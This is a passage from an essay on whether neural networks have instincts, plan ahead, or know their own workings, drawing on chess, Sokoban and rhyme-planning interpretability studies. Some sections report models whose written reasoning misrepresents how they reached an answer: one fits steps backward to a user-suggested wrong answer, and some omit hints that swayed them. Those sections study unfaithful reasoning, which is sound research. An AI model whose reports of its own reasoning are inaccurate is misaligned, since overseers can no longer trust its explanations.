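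Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* separates this argument from another that Lehrman made about inference. Calling a behaviour "instinctive" can suggest that it is widespread in the species, that selection favoured it, and that it develops in the same way in almost any environment. A scientist who finds one of these properties may wrongly assume the others. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, for instance, but they learn this by touching it. In *Innateness and the Sciences* (2006), Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson compared many proposed definitions of "innate" and found none entirely satisfactory. The more useful definitions were not equivalent, and nobody had properly checked how often the properties they describe occur together.

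Neural networks illustrate the danger. Every copy of BT4 plays alike, its skill is in place before a user shows it a position, and its weights don't change during a game. In an animal, these facts would suggest that the behaviour is unlearned, but BT4 learned its skill in training, and they show only that someone copied the weights and stopped training them.

Dhein defends instinct concepts against both of Lehrman's arguments. The objection about development matters less when explaining what produces a behaviour now than when explaining how it came to exist. One can study how a toad's nervous system makes it shoot out its tongue at prey without studying how that nervous system grew. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' intervention on the rook pattern in BT4 shows what the move depends on, whatever the network's history.

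As for inference, Dhein thinks that finding one instinctive property gives scientists a reason to *test* for the others. This seems right as long as they do test, rather than infer the other properties from the label. If a language model's refusals hardly vary between situations, calling them instinctive might prompt a researcher to check whether they also continue when refusing no longer serves any purpose.

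Instinct and learning can also combine in one behaviour. In 1918 the psychologist Wallace Craig proposed that an instinct includes an appetite, which keeps an animal restless until it finds a certain stimulus, and that the animal can learn better ways of finding it. In *Why Animals Have to Learn Their Instincts*, Stewart-Williams notes that play-fighting helps kittens develop the hunting skills typical of cats. He accepts that this process needs some unlearned starting point. "Learned" and "instinctive" are therefore not strict opposites, though a behaviour that is almost entirely learned would still be a strange example of an instinct.

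### Is training a lifetime or an evolution?

BT4's weights started out random, so it learned almost everything it does. If training counts as education, then its queen sacrifices, however automatic, don't meet James's condition that an instinct is performed without previous education, and "habit" would be a better word for them.

The answer changes if we compare training to the evolution of a species and the network's use to the life of one animal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) defended a similar comparison for language models in *Animals vs Ghosts*. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not learn this by twitching its muscles at random and keeping whatever worked, so evolution must have given its brain an excellent starting point. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on a vast number of internet documents. This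 pretraining, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", gives the network a starting point from which training by reward can make progress.

He denies that the result is an animal. Evolution selected animals for survival, whereas pretraining makes a network imitate what people have written, so he calls language models ghosts. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, or might leave them as different from animals as planes are from birds. His claim is therefore about the role of pretraining, and it leaves open whether pretraining produces anything like a zebra's instincts.

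The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a related comparison in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He argued that animals rely much less on clever learning, and much more on wiring specified by their genes, than AI researchers tend to assume. Since training a network does much of what evolution does for an animal, he suggested that one might as well call supervised learning "supervised evolution".

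Zador also emphasised a difference. Take round figures of $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ connections for a human brain. Naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of the wiring would take

$$10^{14}\times\log_2 10^{11}\approx 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or $6\times10^{9}$ bits. A list of the brain's connections would be some 600,000 times too long to fit, so genes must instead encode compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Language models have no similar bottleneck between training and use, because engineers copy every weight.

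In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel used the same point against Karpathy. He argued that three gigabytes of DNA (his figure, and a generous one) cannot hold the strength of every connection in the brain, so evolution mostly gives us a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a network picks up facts and also develops general abilities, including the ability to learn from examples in its context. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep those abilities.

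The reply is good for abilities, but much of what pretraining stores is specific facts, such as the location of the garden Koraku-en, and animals don't inherit facts of that kind. The comparison with instinct therefore fits a model's general ways of responding better than its factual knowledge.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) use an experiment to separate a ready-made skill from an aptitude for learning. In each generation, they trained every network on a task and selected parents by how well they performed afterwards. But the offspring received a slightly mutated copy of the parent's weights from *before* that training, so nothing the parent had learned passed to them directly.

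Evolution gave the networks an aptitude for learning but no useful skill before training. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving platform, networks evolved for 2,000 generations but not yet trained kept the pole up for about five time steps, no better than a random network's seven. Fully trained networks kept it up for 1,000. On another task, learning which attributes belong to which plants and animals, 4,000 generations of evolution cut the training a network needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

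The design partly explains this outcome, because selection didn't depend on what a network could do at birth. A zebra that needed weeks of training before it could run would not survive, so natural selection favours skills that work almost immediately as well as an aptitude for learning. So even if training plays the role of evolution, what it produces isn't necessarily an instinct.

### Sutton's objection and learning from context

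Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects Karpathy's starting point. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that animals try things and see what happens, and that nobody shows them the correct action and makes them copy it. Karpathy agrees on this point, which is one reason he calls pretraining a crude substitute.

Sutton also denies that pretraining can supply any prior knowledge. He says prior knowledge is an early guess about what is true or what would be good to do, and a system that only imitates people can't find out whether it said the right thing. This goes too far, because most documents that mention Koraku-en put it in the right place, so a model that predicts them well also has a good guess about where the garden is. Training by reward can then check many of a model's guesses and build on the good ones. Sutton grants that a model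 can have a goal in mathematics, such as finding a proof, but he thinks the physical world is different because one has to learn the consequences of actions there.

His other objection bears more directly on instinct. Sutton argues that an animal keeps learning throughout its life, and that this learning changes the equivalent of its weights. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so if use is its lifetime, it would seem never to learn anything.

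Patel replied that models do adapt within their context. When an interviewer raised the same point in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." That is true, but it only concerns where a change is stored. Suppose a user tells a model that "lantern" means "cancel the order", and the model interprets the word correctly twenty messages later. By any ordinary standard it has learned something, even if the information disappears when the conversation ends.

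Patel calculates that Llama 3, an older language model from Meta, stored about 0.07 bits in its weights for each piece of text in its training data. In use, it kept about 320 kilobytes of activations for each piece of text in its context, or about 35 million times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference between learning from training and learning from context, because the space set aside for activations isn't the same as the information in them. But it fits Karpathy's description of the weights as a hazy recollection of what the model read, whereas the text in its context is directly available to it.

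Some writers think the comparison with evolution is a bad one. Quintin Pope objects to it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which discusses whether AI abilities will suddenly jump. He argues that training is more like one long lifetime, because it directly changes the weights that later produce the behaviour, whereas most of what each generation of animals learns is lost when they die.

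The table applies James's condition about education under three ways of drawing the comparison. The last column applies his condition about foresight. Whether the network meets that condition depends on what it computes, so the answer is the same in all three cases.

| Behaviour | No previous education, if all training is a lifetime | No previous education, if only pretraining is evolution | No previous education, if all training is evolution | No foresight of the end |
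|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model completes a proverb | Fails | Meets | Meets | Open |
| A language model refuses a request because training by reward favoured refusing | Fails | Fails | Meets | Open |
| BT4, which had no pretraining on text, sacrifices its queen | Fails | Fails | Meets | Disputed |
| A language model follows the user's new meaning for "lantern" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Open |
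| A language model writes a plan and lets it guide the answer | Fails | Fails, if training by reward taught it to plan | Meets | Fails |

Pope's point seems to me decisive for the ordinary meaning of "learned", and it counts against calling a network's trained responses instincts without qualification. The evolutionary comparison is still useful for separating what a model brings to a conversation from what it picks up there. Calling a refusal instinctive in this sense means that the model didn't learn it from the conversation, though it may have learned it at an earlier stage.

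### Instinct as strong bias

So far, this report has treated a behaviour as either learned or not. In *How to Shift Bias* (1996), Peter Turney proposed treating the difference as a matter of degree. As the story of the tanks illustrated, examples alone rarely determine which rule a learning program chooses. Researchers use the word "bias" for everything else that affects the choice, without implying a fault. A program with a strong bias considers few rules or needs a lot of evidence to switch from its preferred rule. Turney compares strong bias to instinct and weak bias to learning.

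He drew on the Baldwin effect, an idea from the 1890s about how learning influences evolution. An animal with half an instinct can complete it by learning, so the half-instinct is already useful and selection can preserve it. But learning takes time and involves mistakes, so in a stable environment selection should gradually replace the learned part with an inherited one.

Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple model of this in 1987. Each of 1,000 simulated creatures had twenty switches and benefited only if all twenty were closed. A gene could fix a switch open, fix it closed, or leave it for the creature to set. Each creature could try up to 1,000 random settings of its unfixed switches. Without learning, only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations was useful, and evolution would probably not find it in the 50 generations they simulated. With learning, average fitness after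 50 generations reached about 11.6 on a scale from 1 to 20.

Turney's own model shows when an instinct is better than learning. A creature must classify 32 cases, and there is a probability $p$ that its teacher labels any given case wrongly. The examiner makes mistakes at the same rate. A creature that relies on a correct instinct passes the whole test with probability

$$(1-p)^{32}$$

while one that copies its teacher passes with probability

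$$(1-2p+2p^2)^{32}$$

because the teacher and examiner must either both be right or both be wrong about each case. If $p$ is 1%, these come to 0.72 and 0.53. The advantage disappears if the instinct is wrong, and a random set of 32 instincts is entirely right only once in about four billion. Accordingly, when Turney let the strength of the bias evolve, it first fell, so that creatures could learn, and rose again once their instincts were mostly right. It ended higher when the labels contained more errors.

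The proposal suggests a way to measure how firmly a language model holds a trained response. One could put examples in its context that support a different response and count how many it takes to change the answer. As a rough idealisation, suppose the weights favour the trained response by 1,000 to 1, and each example favours the alternative by 10 to 1 (both figures are invented). The odds after $n$ examples are then

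$$\frac{1000}{10^{\,n}}$$

to 1, so three examples make the responses equally likely. A response that survived hundreds of examples would have a very strong bias behind it.

However, strength doesn't show where the bias came from. A Glaswegian accent may survive decades abroad, but it is still learned. The proposal also requires deciding which examples count as the data. If they are the training data, a network's bias consists of things like its architecture and training rule, but if they are a conversation, the bias includes all the trained weights. This is the same choice as whether to treat training as a lifetime or as evolution.

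### A network with an instinct by design

Engineers can avoid that choice by building a system in which evolution and lifetime are separate from the start. Grbic and Risi (2020) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* for a simulated agent that moves around a square containing four danger zones. The agent has to find a goal it cannot see, using only the rewards it gets for coming closer. The goal can be in any of four places, but the danger zones never move.

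The agent has two networks. A policy network learns from reward during the agent's life. An "instinctual" network changes only between generations, when the best agents produce mutated copies of themselves. Both receive the agent's position and its distance from nearby dangers, and both propose a movement. In each direction, the agent's actual movement is

$$a = s\,a_{\text{policy}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{instinct}}$$

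where the instinctual network also sets $s$, a number between 0 and 1. When $s$ is close to 0, the instinct overrides whatever the policy network proposes. Evolution also sets the policy network's starting weights, but what an agent learns during its life does not pass to its offspring.

| Agent | Score for approaching the goals (closer to 0 is better) | Average danger-zone violations |
|---|---|---|
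| Complete system | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved policy network that never had an instinctual network | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Complete system with the instinctual network switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Complete system with a random policy network | −13.7 | 33.4 |
| Random policy network that learns from reward alone | −13.3 | 75.9 |

The instinctual network was useful, since only the complete system both avoided the danger zones and came close to the goals. But evolution had also made the rest of the agent more cautious. With the instinctual network switched off, the agent still entered the zones far less often than one that started from random weights. Grbic and Risi say that the instinct can steer even a random policy away from danger, which somewhat overstates the result, because that agent still averaged 33.4 violations.

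The name "instinctual" is fair by James's condition about education, because nothing in the agent's life changes that network. The policy network's evolved starting weights also meet the condition until the agent begins to learn. The arrangement suits the task unusually well because the dangers are the same for every generation and only the goal varies. On Turney's account, an instinct needs this kind of stability. Developers of a language model rarely know so exactly what will stay the same in the model's future world.

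## Does a network plan ahead or only react?

James's definition of instinct excludes foresight, and whether a network has foresight depends on what it computes while it chooses. BT4 would make the same queen sacrifice whether it computed during its single pass that mate follows or had only learned that positions with certain features call for a sacrifice.

### What counts as planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. For a network, this means that its activations represent a future state, that this representation helps cause its present choice, and that the network compares that future with an alternative. A network that meets only the first two conditions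 has look-ahead but doesn't plan in the full sense.

Good play alone is not evidence that a network plans ahead. In chess, a knight that attacks two pieces at once usually wins one of them. A network could learn to play such a move whenever the pieces are arranged to allow it, and it would often win material without representing any later position. Much of the looking ahead may also have happened during training, as it did when AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of a search.

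Finding information about future outputs in a network's activations also isn't enough to show that it plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that always outputs the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, could probably predict many of the model's later outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning. Probes can also detect information that a network never uses.

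Hanna and Ameisen set two causal conditions for planning in language models. In forward planning, a model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would have written "is" anyway, so it planned forward but not backward.

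### A rook that hasn't moved yet

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Leela network older than BT4 looks ahead. It too has fifteen layers and chooses a move in one pass, and its Lichess rating is above 2600. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test which squares its choice of move depends on.

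The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve them, and those that the stronger network got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on its activations for h4, even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

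For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They picked alterations that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weak network. Then they ran the strong network on the original position and replaced its activations at one square with those from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds,

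$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the right first move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations at the square where the rook (or whichever piece makes the third move) will land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. That is enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 13%. In each puzzle the researchers also found the most influential of the unrelated squares, and even these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would bring 50% down to about 37%.

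A second intervention targeted attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares. Each head computes a number for every pair of squares that controls how much information passes from one to the other. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Setting only the number for that pair to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

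Finally, a probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights were right only 15% of the time, so the probe's accuracy depended on what the network had learned.

These figures could all be accurate even if the network does not look ahead. It may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4. It would then need information about h4, and a probe could predict the rook's move from that information. But the network would only be recognising a feature of the current position that correlates with a future move. Neither the probe nor the first intervention rules this out.

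Another experiment better answers the doubt. Some attention heads connect squares in the way a particular piece moves, so that a "rook head" links each square to those a rook could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked the information they carried out of its landing square. They left the connection to the piece's current square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not what the piece would do after it. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

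A network that only recognised familiar patterns would have little use for the squares a rook would attack from h4 while the rook is still on d4. I think this is good evidence that the network represents and uses the consequences of a move nobody has made. It doesn't show that the network weighs one line of play against another, which Jenner and colleagues say they did not test. The puzzles also favour look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the puzzles the researchers started from. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

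*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) went further on both points. It found that a Leela network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions. It also found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves. A good test of whether the network compares these sequences would be to make one look worse and see whether the first move of another becomes more probable as a result. Lin and colleagues did something close to this when they made a pawn look defended and the mating move became less probable. But whether a rook defends a pawn is a fact about the present position, so this result doesn't show that the network compares future sequences.

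Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network drops the right move before producing its answer, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and then been overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors, roughly the network's general preferences about moves, can override look-ahead. The quality of a move therefore doesn't show whether the network looked ahead.

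### Plans in a warehouse

The best evidence for comparison comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues trained a network to play it through reinforcement learning, without giving it a planning procedure or a model of how the game works. One important difference from BT4 is that this network runs its three layers in a loop, three times for every step it takes, and carries its activations over from one step to the next.

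The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the player would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction a box would next leave it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with a plain description of the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several often grew at once.

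The network's plans also changed during play. In some levels it first marked out an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others it reassigned a box to a different target. The researchers also made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra runs through its loop. Over those runs, the probes' predictions of its later actions became steadily more accurate. The routes also adapted when walls appeared or disappeared during play, although walls did not change in training.

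To check that these routes affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. The network normally took the short way. They then altered its activations $g$ at chosen squares by adding the vector $w$ that a probe had learned for a particular prediction,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the position of the square. On the short route they added the vector for "never goes here", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

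| Layer altered | Player takes the long way | The same with random vectors | Box takes the long way | The same with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results make it hard to argue that the arrows merely accompany behaviour that has some other cause. They don't show that the network compares routes, though, because the researchers imposed the worse route. The evidence for comparison is that the network gives up bad routes by itself. This evidence consists of examples, and Bush and colleagues describe it as qualitative. Each square might simply adjust to its neighbours until the arrows fit together, with nothing in the network scoring one route against another. Even without scoring routes, a process that proposes a route, drops it because it is blocked and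 settles on one that works does much of what we want from an evaluation.

The network's ability to use extra time also suggests that it plans, since a pause would have no obvious benefit if the network only had a fixed set of reactions to the board. In versions of the network saved during training, the benefit from standing still at the start correlated with how clearly the probes could read the network's routes.

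### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Writing a rhyming couplet poses a similar problem for a language model. The second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. The model could start the line without a rhyme in mind and look for one at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined whether their model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace the computation, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and people can often name what each one responds to, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound.

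Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, and these had activated features for words that fit. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

They then intervened at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model became likely to end on a different word. The same change at any other position in the prompt had no effect.

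The intended word also influenced the words before it, which is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. Without "rabbit", the model was less likely to compare the hunger to anything, and the wording changed to suit "habit".

The researchers repeated the substitution in 25 other poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. When they added "green" to a poem that began with a line about clouds and rain, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green." When they added "rabbit" instead, the line ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

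After the line break, the model wrote several other words that led up to "green" sensibly. If "green" had come immediately, the strong feature the researchers added might simply have forced the word into the text. A correlation between a feature and a later word can't explain the result either, because the researchers changed the feature and the line changed to match.

The evidence is again weakest for comparison. Two candidate words were active together, and suppressing one led the model to use the other, so the model represented alternatives and some process selected between them. Nobody has shown that the model assessed the lines each word would lead to. It may have produced "rabbit" only because the features for that word were more active, perhaps because of the earlier mention of a carrot.

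Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is selective. They found features for an intended word in only about half the poems they examined, which may mean that their method missed some features or that the model doesn't always plan. Across all the prompts they tried, the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter.

### How common is it?

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion publicly available weights, improvises on the poem task where Haiku plans. On programming problems, it switches between planning and improvising, even from one piece of text to the next.

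Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adapted the rhyme intervention to small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and found no sign that they plan the rhyme at the line break. In one test on Gemma 2 2B, he added a feature for "around" at the line break. The intervention clearly worked, but only on the next word. "Around" became the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, while the rhyme at the end stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "out" still rhymes with the original poem.

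Jacopin also ran a test on Gemma that doesn't use features, so picking the wrong ones can't explain a failure. He took two poems that were identical except for the word that set the rhyme, and copied all the activations at the line break from one to the other. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. He concludes that he failed to find planning in these models, not that he proved they improvise. An earlier paper of his had seemed to confirm Anthropic's finding on small models, but in July he added a correction in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026). The intervention had worked at the last position before the rhyming word, where a model has nothing left to plan.

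Whether a model plans ahead seems to depend partly on its size. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models from three families at more than ten sizes. The probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But when the researchers swapped activations there, only the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 depended on that information. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the break after the first line of a couplet but inactive after the second, when there is no rhyme left to prepare.

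| Model | Does changing the line break change the rhyme? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | Jacopin |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | Jacopin |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | *What's the plan?* |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | *What's the plan?* |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Ma and Rui |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) | Yes, in 70% of cases in a random sample of 25 poems | Lindsey and colleagues |

The rows aren't fully comparable. Adding something to a model's activations shows that the model can respond to it, whereas swapping in activations from another poem tests whether the model depends on what is normally there. Gemma 2 9B might pass the first test, which is easier, but fail the second.

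Hanna and Ameisen found planning over a much shorter distance. They had models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model needs to have "accountant" ready in order to write "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-weight model usually got "an" right, and this depended on features for the coming noun, since removing them made it worse at choosing "an". Strengthening those features in cases where a model had failed brought large improvements. Lacking the right noun doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors, because in a similar task some of them correctly calculated that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

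The same models did less well on couplets. The larger ones carried the rhyme forward from the end of the first line, and changing the features for that rhyme there gave the second line a new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. These models mostly start the second line without preparing its ending, and retrieve the rhyme from the first line as they approach the last word.

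Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may explain why planning appears so late. In pretraining, a model always continues from the correct text, so even if it would have chosen the wrong article, the text supplies the right one before the model predicts the next word. A model that learns by reward has to continue from its own mistakes, so this kind of training may favor planning more. If they are right, the amount of planning depends on how a model was trained as well as on its size. The largest models of 2026 also get a lot of training by reward, so results from small open models are weak evidence that the largest models only react.

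### Does writing the steps make it deliberation?

A language model's chain of thought can show everything that planning requires: possible futures, a comparison between them and a choice. For example, a model might write that taking a pawn would lose a rook, that retreating would keep the material level, and that it will therefore retreat. Engineers wrote AlphaGo Zero's search so that its results determined the move, but nothing similar guarantees that a language model's answer depends on the reasoning written before it.

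Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which the dependence ran the other way. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that five times 0.8 is 4, and that the answer was therefore 4. Inside the model, the 0.8 came from the suggested answer. It had taken the 4 and worked out which cosine would produce it. (If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the right answer is 3.)

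A reader's comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, likens the false calculation to the rhyme. In both cases the model has the ending first and writes something that leads to it. I find the comparison helpful because it separates foresight from deliberation, which usually go together. In the false calculation, the model prepares for an answer it hasn't yet written, but it doesn't deliberate about what the answer should be.

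A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for newer ones may well be different.

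Those figures show that written reasoning is often incomplete, but not that it has no effect. A person who properly checks a colleague's tip and forgets to mention the colleague has still deliberated. The questions also had short answers that a model could sometimes reach without writing anything, so writing out the reasoning was less necessary than it would be in a long proof.

Comparing results with and without the written steps gives a better idea of whether they matter. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hard problems when it has to answer at once and 90% when it can write first. Then writing made the difference for at least 70 problems in every 100. But the gain might come from the extra computing, because the model makes another pass through its layers for each piece of text it writes. Changing a step tests whether its content matters. If the model has written that a room is 6 metres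 long, and someone changes this to 7 before the model continues, an answer that grows accordingly depends on the content of that step. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't use the step.

So a chain of thought can turn a quick judgement into deliberation, but it may do so for some answers and not others. The same model may calculate carefully on one problem, and on the next give reasons for a conclusion it had reached before it began to write.

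### What foresight does to the labels

When the chess network's choice of a knight sacrifice depends on what a rook will do two moves later, the choice isn't an instinct in James's sense, even setting aside that the network learned it. It could still be an intuition, because an intuition is usually understood as a judgement that arrives without conscious steps, which leaves room for any amount of hidden computation. The result fits less well with Herbert Simon's view that intuition is only recognition, because working out the consequences of an imaginary rook move goes beyond recognition. In positions where learned preferences override the look-ahead, recognition may again be the better description of what decides the move.

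The Sokoban network is even further from instinct, since it predicts the results of its pushes and changes its route when the first one won't work. Intuition doesn't quite fit either, because the network improves when it has time to compute, which we normally associate with deliberation, although it never puts anything into words.

With poetry, the label depends on the model. Haiku already had "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line, so its choice of "like" involved foresight. If a rhyme simply came to a human poet, she would call that an intuition, though she could still write the rest of the line with care. The experiments found no sign that Gemma 2 2B uses a future rhyme at the line break, so on this evidence the start of its line meets James's condition that instinct acts without foresight. But Gemma learned to write that way, so "habit" describes this better than "instinct" does.

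When written reasoning really produces a model's answer, the answer is neither intuition nor instinct, because the steps are explicit and involve planning toward a result. But if the model fitted the steps to an answer it already had, that answer may still be an intuition with an argument added afterwards. Neither case settles whether the answer is knowledge, since a person can have knowledge with or without foresight.

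## Is a network aware of what it has learned?

A chess network can only output judgements about moves and positions. If it represents a future rook move, that information can influence its play, but the network can't report it or use it for anything else. In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge *in* a system from knowledge available *to* the system. A child who has learned a piano piece by rote may be able to play it only from the beginning. Her knowledge becomes available to her when she can also start in the middle or borrow a phrase for another tune.

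Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that people do this by building new representations of what they can already do. Dennett (1993), in his commentary *Learning & Labeling*, quotes their claim that such a mind "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented".

Knowledge that is available to a system in this way comes close to access awareness in Block's sense. One can ask language models about themselves, but their answers would not establish that they have such awareness. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they could produce plausible reports without any access.

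### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. One path through the network estimates the sum, and another works out its last digit. Suppose, for illustration, that the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second path combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, so the sum must end in 5, and the only number in that range that does is 95.

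When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The likely reason is that the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but learned to do sums by having its weights adjusted until the answers came out right. Nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method. The method it uses is in the network, but evidently isn't available when it writes the explanation.

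People also misreport the causes of their judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it might have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by considering what would plausibly cause it, which is why outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to give the same explanations.

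So a false account of its own arithmetic doesn't distinguish the model from a person with an intuition. A nurse who correctly senses an infection may also name the wrong sign. But she knows that she is worried about the baby, and the shoppers knew which pair they preferred. People with an intuition usually know what they have judged but know little about what produced the judgement. We therefore need to ask whether a network has access to anything about itself, even if it has no access to how it adds.

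### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

If a model has access to its own tendencies, it should predict its own behavior better than an outsider can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about hypothetical prompts. For example, they might ask a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The model had to predict without writing any reasoning first.

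Models that had not been trained for the task did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

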